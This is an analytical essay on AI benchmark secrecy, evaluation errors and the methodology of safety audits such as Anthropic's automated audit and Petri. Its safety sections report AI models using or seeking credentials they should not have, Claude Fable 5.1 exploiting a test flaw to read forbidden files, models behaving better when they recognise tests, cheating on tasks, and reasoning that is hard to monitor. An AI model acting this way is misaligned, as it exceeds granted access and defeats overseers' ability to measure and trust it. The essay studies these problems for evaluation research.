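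Truong and colleagues also cite research that counts against secrecy. Hiding the rules can make an evaluation less accurate if the examiner misjudges what examinees believe about those rules, and groups that share information can work out a hidden rule better than others. A company that has had dozens of models tested can probably guess what a private test rewards better than a university group with its first model. Secrecy may therefore favour insiders, which is also one of the main complaints of those who want everything open.

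### How long errors lasted

Making a test public hasn't led people to find its errors quickly. GSM8K was public for more than three years before researchers released a cleaned version, GSM8K-Platinum, in 2025. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and published its audit of the faulty tasks in February 2026. By comparison, the errors in FrontierMath, which is almost entirely private, lasted about 18 months. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) says that most benchmarks are rarely revised after release because checking thousands of specialised questions by hand is so expensive.

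What openness did add in the case of GSM8K was that outsiders could repair the test without asking anyone, and others could check their corrections. The repair mattered a great deal for the ranking. DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest score before it and the second-highest after it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B had made equally many errors on the original, but on the cleaned version Llama made eight times as many. Models solved nearly all the sound questions, so the faulty ones had decided much of the order. (*Fantastic Bugs* puts the share of invalid questions at about 5%, but 88 of the 997 questions in its own analysis, or 9%, carry that label.)

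Readers depend on Epoch AI's account of which FrontierMath problems were wrong and whether the new answers are right. Epoch had little to gain by announcing that 42% of its benchmark was faulty, so the account is believable. But Epoch's original estimate of 7% was also made in good faith, as far as anyone knows, and outsiders had no way to check it.

People who take a public test also have a reason to report its faults, as they did for Terminal-Bench. A developer whose model loses a point because of a wrong answer key on a private test never finds out. Making the test public lets that developer find the error, though it doesn't guarantee that anyone will look.

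### Who pays the examiner, and who can be examined?

Scale AI sells training data to AI developers and also ranks their models on its private SEAL leaderboards. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, show a company page listing OpenAI and Cohere as customers. They worry that such a company could design tests that suit its clients, or that its staff could come to prefer the style of the answers they wrote for a client's training data.

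To estimate the second effect, Bansal and Maini had GPT-4o play the staff of one imaginary company and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the staff of another. Each model wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a copy of the same Mistral model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then judged the two copies' answers to about 800 queries. GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on its own answers 50.7% of the time, while Claude preferred that copy only 39.1% of the time. In simulated Arena-style ratings, that copy scored 44 points lower with Claude as the judge than with GPT-4o.

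The difference of nearly 12 percentage points is too large to be chance, but comparing two judges doesn't reveal how biased each one is. If an impartial judge would have chosen GPT-4o's copy 45% of the time, both judges favoured their own copy by about 6 points. If the impartial figure is 51%, only Claude was biased. The experiment also used the greatest possible overlap between training and evaluation, since a single model wrote all the training answers and then judged the results. A real company employs many people, and Bansal and Maini say they don't see this effect in SEAL's actual rankings. The experiment shows that an evaluator can be biased without intending it, but not how biased any existing evaluator is. Bansal and Maini suggest that evaluators disclose their financial interests publicly and separate the staff who sell data from those who test models, as financial firms do.

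A developer can also have a special relationship with the organization that runs the test, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath, or submit a different model from the one it releases. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 Maverick for conversational style and entered it on Chatbot Arena, though it differed substantially from the public model. Readers of a private leaderboard need to know exactly which model the owner tested, because they can't run the test on the public model to compare.

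Whether anyone can challenge a score on a private test depends on what else is public. OpenAI could dispute ARC Prize's scores on ARC-AGI-3 because it knew how the harness worked and could run the public games with two settings changed. But it could not have found a faulty private game this way.

Small developers and academics can run a public test whenever they like, but for a private one they need the owner's cooperation. ARC Prize's revenue threshold and its limit on open-source entries protect the questions, but they also leave most models without an official score. NIST lets any vendor take part in its face recognition tests, which it can do more easily because vendors submit their algorithms and NIST doesn't have to send out the data.

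### Private questions and a public design

Truong and colleagues propose a compromise. A benchmark's owner would keep the content private, meaning the questions, answers and scoring rules, and publish the design, meaning a definition of the ability being measured and evidence that the scores reflect it. They compare five existing tests:

| Test | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|
| SAT (US college admission test) | Current questions | Specifications, the reasons for them, studies of how well scores predict college grades |
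| NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test | Test data, often even afterwards | Protocols, standard error measures, detailed reports |
| Scale AI's SEAL | Questions and thresholds | Broad subjects and general method |
| Chatbot Arena | New questions, until users ask them | Voting rules, rating formula, votes |
| Stanford's HELM | Some medical items | Nearly everything else |

The SAT and NIST's test come closest to the proposal. The SAT's owner, the College Board, compares scores with students' later college grades, including for different demographic groups, so readers can judge whether the test is useful without seeing any questions. An AI benchmark could similarly check whether scores on a private programming test predict how often software maintainers accept a model's work. NIST publishes rankings along with error analyses that cover differences between demographic groups, and as a government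 institute it doesn't compete with the vendors.

Truong and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with the SAT has limits. A student remembers few of the questions, while a company that hosts a model can store them all. They conclude that AI tests need even stricter secrecy and new questions at regular intervals.

HELM has the opposite problem, since developers can train on nearly all of it. SEAL protects its questions by excluding models that may already have received them, but outsiders can't reproduce its results or analyse the errors. Chatbot Arena constantly gets new questions from its users, but the conversations it releases help developers prepare. Bansal and Maini say that developers have trained models such as Gemma on these conversations to raise the models' ratings.

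Truong and colleagues blame some of Arena's troubles on its public rating formula and say that owners should hide such formulas, although elsewhere they want scoring criteria to be public. Publishing the scoring rules is the better choice. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated cheating, and a reader who didn't know the rule couldn't have interpreted either figure. Hiding Arena's formula also wouldn't have stopped Meta from trying 27 variants, because Meta only needed to see which one scored highest.

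The five cases illustrate the proposal but don't test it. None fits it completely, and the ratings of how much people trust each organisation are the paper's own judgments. It rates trust in HELM as high, and six of its seven authors list an affiliation with Stanford, where HELM was developed. The cases do show that an owner can reveal a lot about a test without revealing its questions.

### What a public design gives away

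A detailed design also shows developers what to train for. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design*, a textbook chapter, distinguishes three things that a test's owner could hide: the ability, such as mathematical reasoning; the distribution, or how the owner generates or selects problems; and the set of problems on the current test. Hiding only the set stops developers from memorising the problems, but they can still specialise in problems of that kind.

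To judge whether a test measures mathematical reasoning, outsiders want to know its topics, formats and difficulty. These details largely describe the distribution of test questions, so publishing them also helps developers prepare their models for the test. In the earlier example, they could easily make a developer more than 75% sure that the test covers coding. In Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' experiments, this kind of preparation accounted for most of the newer models' lead.

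Another example in the chapter is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades AI companies on what they disclose. Scores jumped after the first edition, which the chapter attributes to companies learning which indicators counted. This is less clearly gaming, because a company that discloses more on those indicators has become more transparent about them, even if not overall.

The chapter's solution is to publish a definition of the ability and separate tests of it, while hiding the real questions and how the owner selects them. Outsiders can then examine the public tests, and developers can practise on them without learning exactly what the private test rewards. But outsiders have to trust that the hidden questions measure the same ability. A model's scores on the public and private tests may agree because both measure the ability well or because both have the same weakness.

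It is also hard to keep the distribution of questions hidden while tracking a long trend. Developers gradually learn what the test rewards if the kinds of question stay the same. Changing them every year makes it harder to specialise, but then the scores can't be compared across years without linking. A stable, publicly described test is probably better for tracking a trend, because readers can at least see what kind of preparation may have raised the scores.

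### M-GATE's stated trade-offs

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) describes a recent test that follows much of this compromise. The test comes from the TrainAI team at RWS, a language-services company, and covers 30 languages with two tasks, each with 100 items per language. In one task, a model decides whether a sentence is grammatical. In the other, it translates an English sentence into another language and back, and three judge models assess how much of the meaning survived.

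The team withholds the live sentences, their intended meanings and the examples used for scoring. It publishes the prompts, the judges' instructions, and the procedures for writing and checking items, and it plans to release a simplified harness. It also releases unused benchmark items as samples, about 10 to 20 per language for the grammar task. To validate the judges, three linguists scored 300 of the translations, and their average scores correlated at 0.78 with the judges' averages.

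Burkert and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't rerun the test items to check a score. They also note that some providers don't offer terms that rule out training on the questions, and that they don't currently replace items, so the items become more exposed over time. Providers never receive the correct answers, though, and would need professional linguists to work them out.

Burkert and colleagues argue that readers can trust the scores without seeing the items because the judges agree with human experts. This argument applies to the translation task but not to the grammar task, where the score depends on the linguists' labels. The grammar results are also the most surprising, since the two best models answer only about 68% of the items correctly and the median model does no better than guessing.

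The team selected sentences that several models had apparently misjudged, which also favours sentences with wrong labels. Suppose linguists write 1,000 sentences and mislabel 20 of them, and models judge 90% of all sentences correctly. The models will appear to fail on 98 of the 980 correctly labelled sentences and on 18 of the 20 mislabelled ones, where a correct judgment is marked as an error. If the team keeps only these 116 apparent failures, 16% of the test is mislabelled, compared with 2% of the original sentences.

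M-GATE's linguists checked each other's items, which should have removed many wrong labels. Even if 16% of the labels were wrong, someone who judged every sentence correctly would score 84%, so wrong labels alone can't explain why most models score near 50%. But outsiders can't find out how many labels are wrong. They would probably want to check first the 25 items that models answered correctly in fewer than 5% of runs. Releasing those would use up less than 1% of the grammar items.

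### How outsiders can check a private test

Sample items show the test's format and, if the owner chooses them at random, its typical quality. Hand-picked samples may be better than the rest of the test. Owners can also give researchers access to the whole set under an agreement. *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) lists this arrangement as a category between public and closed.

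An outside auditor with full access needn't check every item. A random sample of 30 FrontierMath problems would be expected to contain about 2 faulty ones at Epoch's original error estimate of 7%, but about 13 at the rate Epoch later found. Even such a small audit could have revealed that the estimate was badly wrong, if the auditor knew enough mathematics to recognise the errors. Readers would still have to trust the auditor, so it matters who chooses and pays them. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) proposes spreading this job among many reviewers and giving more weight to those with a good record.

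A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. Cruz and Aji suggest that organisers publish the hash of the encrypted test before they evaluate any models, so that anyone who later receives the file can confirm that it hasn't changed. The hash can't show that the questions were good, that nobody had seen them, or that the organisers used that file to produce the scores. If the organisers have to correct an error, Cruz and Aji want them to disclose it, fix it and rerun every entry.

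Results for each question are useful even if the questions themselves stay secret. Models with high total scores should answer a sound question correctly more often than models with low ones. If the weaker models do better, the answer key may be wrong. *Fantastic Bugs* uses such patterns to select questions for expert review, and on nine benchmarks up to 84% of the selected questions were faulty. Outsiders could select suspicious questions from a table of right and wrong answers and ask the owner to check them. The method can't find a faulty question that every model fails, which often happens when a very hard problem has a wrong key. It can also flag sound questions if the test mixes unrelated abilities.

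The same kind of table can expose doubtful claims about rankings. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) uses public per-item results and submission records to check whether a model's published lead could have come from its developer testing several variants and choosing the best. Failing this check doesn't prove that the developer did this.

However, per-item results can give away answers. If a provider has stored M-GATE's yes-or-no grammar questions and its model's replies, a list of which replies were right gives it the complete answer key. Publishing the results in random order, without the original item numbers, would make them much harder to match to the stored questions and replies.

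The most complete remedy is to release the test after it is retired. Cruz and Aji propose an "Olympiad" in which organisers keep even the types of task secret, developers commit to a model before the event, and one harness runs all the entries. Afterwards the organisers publish the tasks, scoring code and harness. Outsiders can then find errors, and the organisers can regrade saved answers. But next year's models may train on the published tasks, so each event fairly compares only the models that entered it.

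To keep scores comparable from year to year, a test's owner could release a random fifth of the questions each year and replace them with new ones. Tests a year apart would still share 80% of their questions, which is enough to compare scores between them if those questions haven't leaked. Because the released questions are chosen at random, the share in which outsiders find errors also gives an estimate of the share with errors among the questions that remain secret.

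## What is different when the evaluation measures safety?

Most safety evaluations measure either how often a model misbehaves or whether it has become skilled enough at something dangerous, such as hacking, to need stronger safeguards. Tests of dangerous skills work much like other capability tests. Tests of misbehaviour are harder to keep comparable, because how often a model lies or helps criminals depends on the situations the tester puts it in.

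Suppose a model misbehaves in 30% of scenarios that strongly tempt it and in 1% of ordinary ones. If a tenth of the scenarios are tempting, its overall rate is 3.9%. If the tester adds tempting scenarios until they make up three tenths, the rate rises to 9.7%, although the model is the same.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports the company's tests of the model, describes a search of training sessions for cases where the model used, or looked for, passwords and keys it shouldn't have. In a fixed set of training environments that earlier models had also used, every model's rate was below 0.01%, and the search found no cases for Mythos 5.1. Across all its training environments, including newer ones, the rate was 0.43%. Comparing that figure with an older model's rate on the fixed set would misleadingly make Mythos 5.1 look more than 40 times worse. But searching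 only the fixed set would have missed the problem, because it apparently offered few opportunities for this kind of misuse.

### How Anthropic's audit changed from card to card

Anthropic's main test of misbehaviour is an automated audit. An auditor model receives a short description of a scenario, plays the user, and invents tools and their results. It can also rewind the conversation and try another approach. A judge model then scores the transcript for traits such as deceiving the user. Four system cards, beginning with Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1, show how much the audit changed in 13 months:

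| New model | Date | Scenarios | Sessions per model | Auditor | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 290 | 1,160 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 600 | about 1,800 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 770 | about 2,400 | Claude Opus 4.5, helpful-only | Claude Opus 4.5, helpful-only |
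| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | about 2,100 | about 4,100 | Claude Mythos 5 and a helpful-only variant | Claude Mythos 5 |

(A helpful-only model is a version without safeguards. One caption in the Opus 4.6 card names Opus 4 as the judge instead of Opus 4.5.)

Anthropic also updates the grading criteria for each generation of models. These changes are justified because newer auditors can run more demanding scenarios and people find new ways to misuse models. For the release of Claude Sonnet 5, for example, Anthropic updated its tests of long conversations to keep up with new threats.

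In each of these audits, Anthropic also ran some older models on the new version. The Opus 4.6 card states that all models were tested with the same auditor, judge and instructions. Comparisons within a card are therefore much more reliable than comparisons between cards. The Opus 4.1 card says that absolute scores "should not be relied upon", and the Mythos 5.1 card calls scores "valuable primarily for comparing models". One reason is that the judge scores nearly every transcript on every trait. A conversation about personal finance counts towards the average for harmful sexual content, so adding finance scenarios would lower that average for every model.

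To follow a longer trend, a reader has to link the cards through models they share. In November, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5 had improved on Opus 4.1 by over 60% in overall misaligned behaviour. In February, Opus 4.6 scored about the same as Opus 4.5 on the new version of the evaluation. These results suggest that Opus 4.6 is also much better than Opus 4.1, but the 60% figure would hold only if Opus 4.5's lead were equally large under the new scenarios and judge.

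The average also hides how severe the misbehaviour is. In Anthropic's example, one model gives detailed help with chemical weapons in a quarter of cases, and another always helps to sabotage a friend's birthday party. Both might get a similar middling score for cooperating with misuse.

### Tests built from older models' failures

Backfilling doesn't make a comparison fair if the tester chose the scenarios because an older model had failed them. Suppose an older model A and a newer model B each flatter the user in 20% of conversations, and A's failures are unrelated to B's. If the tester collects 100 conversations in which A flattered the user, B will fail about 20 of them. B then appears to fail one-fifth as often as A, although the two models are equally good. A may do better if the tester has it answer again, but the selection still favours B.

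Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 for sycophancy (excessive agreement or praise) using 260 turns from real conversations in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic. Anthropic acknowledges that a better result may reflect less sycophancy in these contexts, not in general. Some scenarios in the 2026 audit similarly continue real sessions in which a model had acted recklessly.

Repairing a test can also remove what it was measuring. An outside partner of Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5.1 had used a flaw in the test environment to read files it shouldn't have had access to. A search of old records showed that Fable 5 had done the same. The partner tested Opus 5 only after fixing the flaw, so, as Anthropic points out, nobody knows what Opus 5 would have done. Closing such a loophole makes the scores of a capability test fairer, but in a safety test, whether the model uses the loophole may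 be the most interesting result.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Developers reward good behaviour during training, often in artificial scenarios that resemble safety tests, so a model can learn to be especially careful in such scenarios without becoming equally careful in real use. Let r be the share of scenarios that the model recognises as tests, k its rate of misbehaviour in those, and m its rate in the others. Then

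measured rate = r × k + (1 − r) × m

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the test scenarios it recognises as tests and 10% of those it doesn't. If it recognises 10% of the scenarios, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 9.2%. If its successor recognises half of them and is otherwise identical, its measured rate is 6%. Measured misbehaviour has fallen by about a third, but in real use both models misbehave 10% of the time. Running both on the same version of the test doesn't help, because the newer model recognises more of it.

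Suspicion of being tested seems to have had only a small effect on Opus 4.6's audit results. Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal signals of being in a test and repeated the audit. Some misbehaviour increased modestly, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from developers, and the effects elsewhere were limited, according to the results quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6* by the blogger thezvi. Anthropic concluded that a much less suspicious Opus 4.6 would have done only slightly worse in the audit and still much better than Opus 4.1.

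Counting how often a model mentions being tested isn't enough to correct for its ability to recognize tests. Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested less often than Opus 4.5 did, but other analyses suggested that it could often tell a test from real use without saying so. The count may become less reliable with newer models. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is among its best models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

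### Petri, a public version of the audit

Outsiders can't run Anthropic's internal audit, but they can run Petri, an open-source tool based on it. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced the tool in October with 111 published scenarios and results for 14 models from several companies. Because the scenarios are public, anyone can read them, question them and run them on any model. According to Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute made Petri a major part of how it tests whether models would sabotage AI research.

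Petri's first results show how much the choice of auditor and judge matters. Anthropic tried five models in both roles, giving 25 combinations. As a judge, GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than the other judges did. When the same judge scored the same transcripts twice, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.75 to 0.85. With an earlier version of the auditor's instructions, o4-mini had drawn out much more misbehaviour than the other auditors, so even a change of wording can affect the results. A model can also appear safe because it is weak. GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2 often failed to call their tools correctly, which gave them fewer ways to do harm.

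Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, rewrote many of the old ones and replaced all the auditors and judges. A new filter also made the auditor rewrite anything that looked unrealistic. To measure the effect of the realism changes, Anthropic ran ten models with and without them. For Claude models, mentions of being tested fell by a median of 21.7% with the rewritten scenarios, 37.2% with the filter and 47.3% with both.

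For most models, the overall rate of misaligned behaviour stayed about the same, but several models now took drastic action on their own less often. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic's researchers found that this was probably because they had made the temptations so subtle that some models didn't notice them. Someone comparing scores from the two versions could mistake the drop for better behaviour.

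Version 3.0 separates the auditor from the model under test, so users can adjust each one. An add-on called Dish runs the audit with the model's real system prompt and scaffold. In related work, Anthropic measured realism by how often a judge model mistook an audit transcript for a real one. Giving the auditor real prompts, tools and code raised this rate from 4.6% to 32.8% in scenarios that tempt a model to cheat on a programming task.

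Anthropic has handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that develops evaluations, to keep it independent of any AI company. Meridian Labs keeps the code of version 2 available, but a tester who reruns it in a few years will probably have to replace the auditor and judge models, because their developers will have retired them. Since version 3.0.6, when a judge refuses to score a transcript, Petri keeps the transcript and records no score. If judges refuse mostly when the content is very harmful, the average score leaves out some of the worst behaviour, and switching to a judge that refuses less often could make models look worse.

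Anthropic said from the start that Petri was "not primarily built to be a benchmark", and it encourages users to change the scenarios and scoring. A model's Petri score therefore means little without the version, scenarios, auditor and judge. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* tells users of Bloom, a related tool that generates its own scenarios, to cite the full configuration with every result.

### Does publishing the scenarios spoil them?

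Published scenarios can get into training data the same way published exam questions do, and a developer can also train a model to behave well in exactly those scenarios. The model may be able to behave well just by recognising the scenario, without having memorised an answer.

Keeping the scenarios private may help less than it does in a capability test, because the auditor's style can also reveal that the model is being tested. Anthropic found that Petri's auditor used the word "curious" 233 times as often as real users did, and "genuine" 183 times as often. Some scenarios also contained dates earlier than the end of the model's training data, which showed that the conversation couldn't be live. A model that has learned such clues from published transcripts could use them to recognise even a new scenario as a test.

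The Opus 4.5 card gives one comparison of internal and public tests. In fewer than 10% of internal sessions, the model discussed the possibility that it was being tested. In sessions with a development version of Petri, it clearly speculated about this less than 5% of the time. This is very weak evidence that publication did no harm, because the two figures are worded differently and come from different scenarios, and Anthropic ran the Petri test on a preview of Opus 4.5. The development version also apparently had the 181 scenarios of Petri 2.0. Of these, 70 were still unpublished and the rest had been public for less than two months, so few could have reached the model's training data. Meridian Labs could measure the effect of publication by publishing only a random half of its next set of scenarios.

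### Why did the cyber doubling time fall from 8 months to 4.7?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures dangerous skills with time horizons like METR's, but it uses hacking tasks and a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that the institute's estimate of the horizon's doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. These doubling times correspond to growth by factors of 2.8 and 5.9 a year.

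AISI doesn't break down the change into the effects of new models, new tasks and new methods, but its figures rule out some explanations:

- Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 didn't cause the revision, because AISI reported on them only after making the February estimate. Both then exceeded even the faster trend.
- No other single model explains it either. Leaving out any one model changes the February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.
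- The choice of 80% success isn't the reason, since the November estimate was 8 months for both 50% and 80%.
- AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Newer models benefit more from larger limits, so a constant limit should make measured growth slower, not faster.

Several new models together could have caused the change, especially as AISI says its earlier estimates relied on even fewer models. The starting date may also have contributed. The February trend begins in late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and AISI doesn't give the starting date of the November trend. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by the firm Lyptus Research in which moving the starting date from 2019 to 2024 shortened the estimated doubling time from 9.8 months to 5.7 months.

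AISI could find out by refitting the February trend without the models added since November. If the result were close to 8 months, the new models would be responsible, but if it stayed near 4.7, the cause would be the tasks or the method. Either way, 4.7 months is plausible for the recent period, because AISI gets 4.2 months from METR's data on software tasks since late 2024.

The newest results are harder to interpret because the models can solve nearly all of the test. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The limit keeps old and new models comparable, but it understates what an attacker using more tokens could do. AISI therefore also runs two simulated attacks on small company networks with up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the usual limit.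 A later version of Mythos Preview completed both, including one that no model had solved before, so results for different versions of Mythos Preview can reflect different levels of skill.

### Safety thresholds that depend on changing tests

AI companies' safety frameworks typically require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability. A company therefore needs to know the model's absolute level, but tests that change over time are better at showing which of two models is ahead. The rate of progress also affects how early the company has to prepare. If a threshold is three doublings away, it has 24 months at AISI's older rate and 14 months at the newer one.

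A test can also become saturated just when the company needs a clear answer. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported that the helpful-only version was well below the level needed to run an online influence campaign by itself. Less than six weeks later, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people. Both objections are reasonable, but Anthropic could have raised the second before seeing the score. A framework should say in advance what happens if a test becomes unusable, and the cautious choice is to treat the threshold as reached until a better test shows otherwise.

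Anthropic already does something similar for its lower threshold on chemical and biological weapons, which is about whether a model can significantly help people who have basic technical training. Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether a model has reached this threshold, so it applies the safeguards to Opus 5 as if it had. Small changes to the test then no longer affect whether the safeguards apply.

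The higher threshold, for novel weapons, is still in dispute, and Anthropic has changed its wording. thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help threat actors", but now requires a model to replace the scarce expertise of leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a revision in its policy and a clarification in the Opus 4.8 card. thezvi considers the new threshold strictly harder to reach. If so, a model that falls short of it might still have reached the old one. Anthropic could remove this doubt by judging each new model against both wordings for a while, just as a benchmark's owner can run a few models on both versions of a test.

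Anthropic also relied partly on a comparison when it judged Opus 5 to be below the higher threshold. It had already placed Mythos 5, which was stronger in this field, below that threshold. This reasoning works well for a weaker model, but it can't show that a model stronger than all its predecessors is below the threshold. A series of small gains could also cross the threshold without any single gain looking important. In August 2025, Anthropic guarded against this by comparing each model with the last one that had gone through a full assessment, not with the latest release. A new full assessment was due if automated tests showed a large enough gain or if six months' worth of improvements had accumulated. The second condition matters because a saturated test can't show a large gain.

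Evidence other than test scores can change a risk assessment. In September 2026, Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 in the behaviour audit, but Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It did so because Anthropic was more uncertain after several incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.
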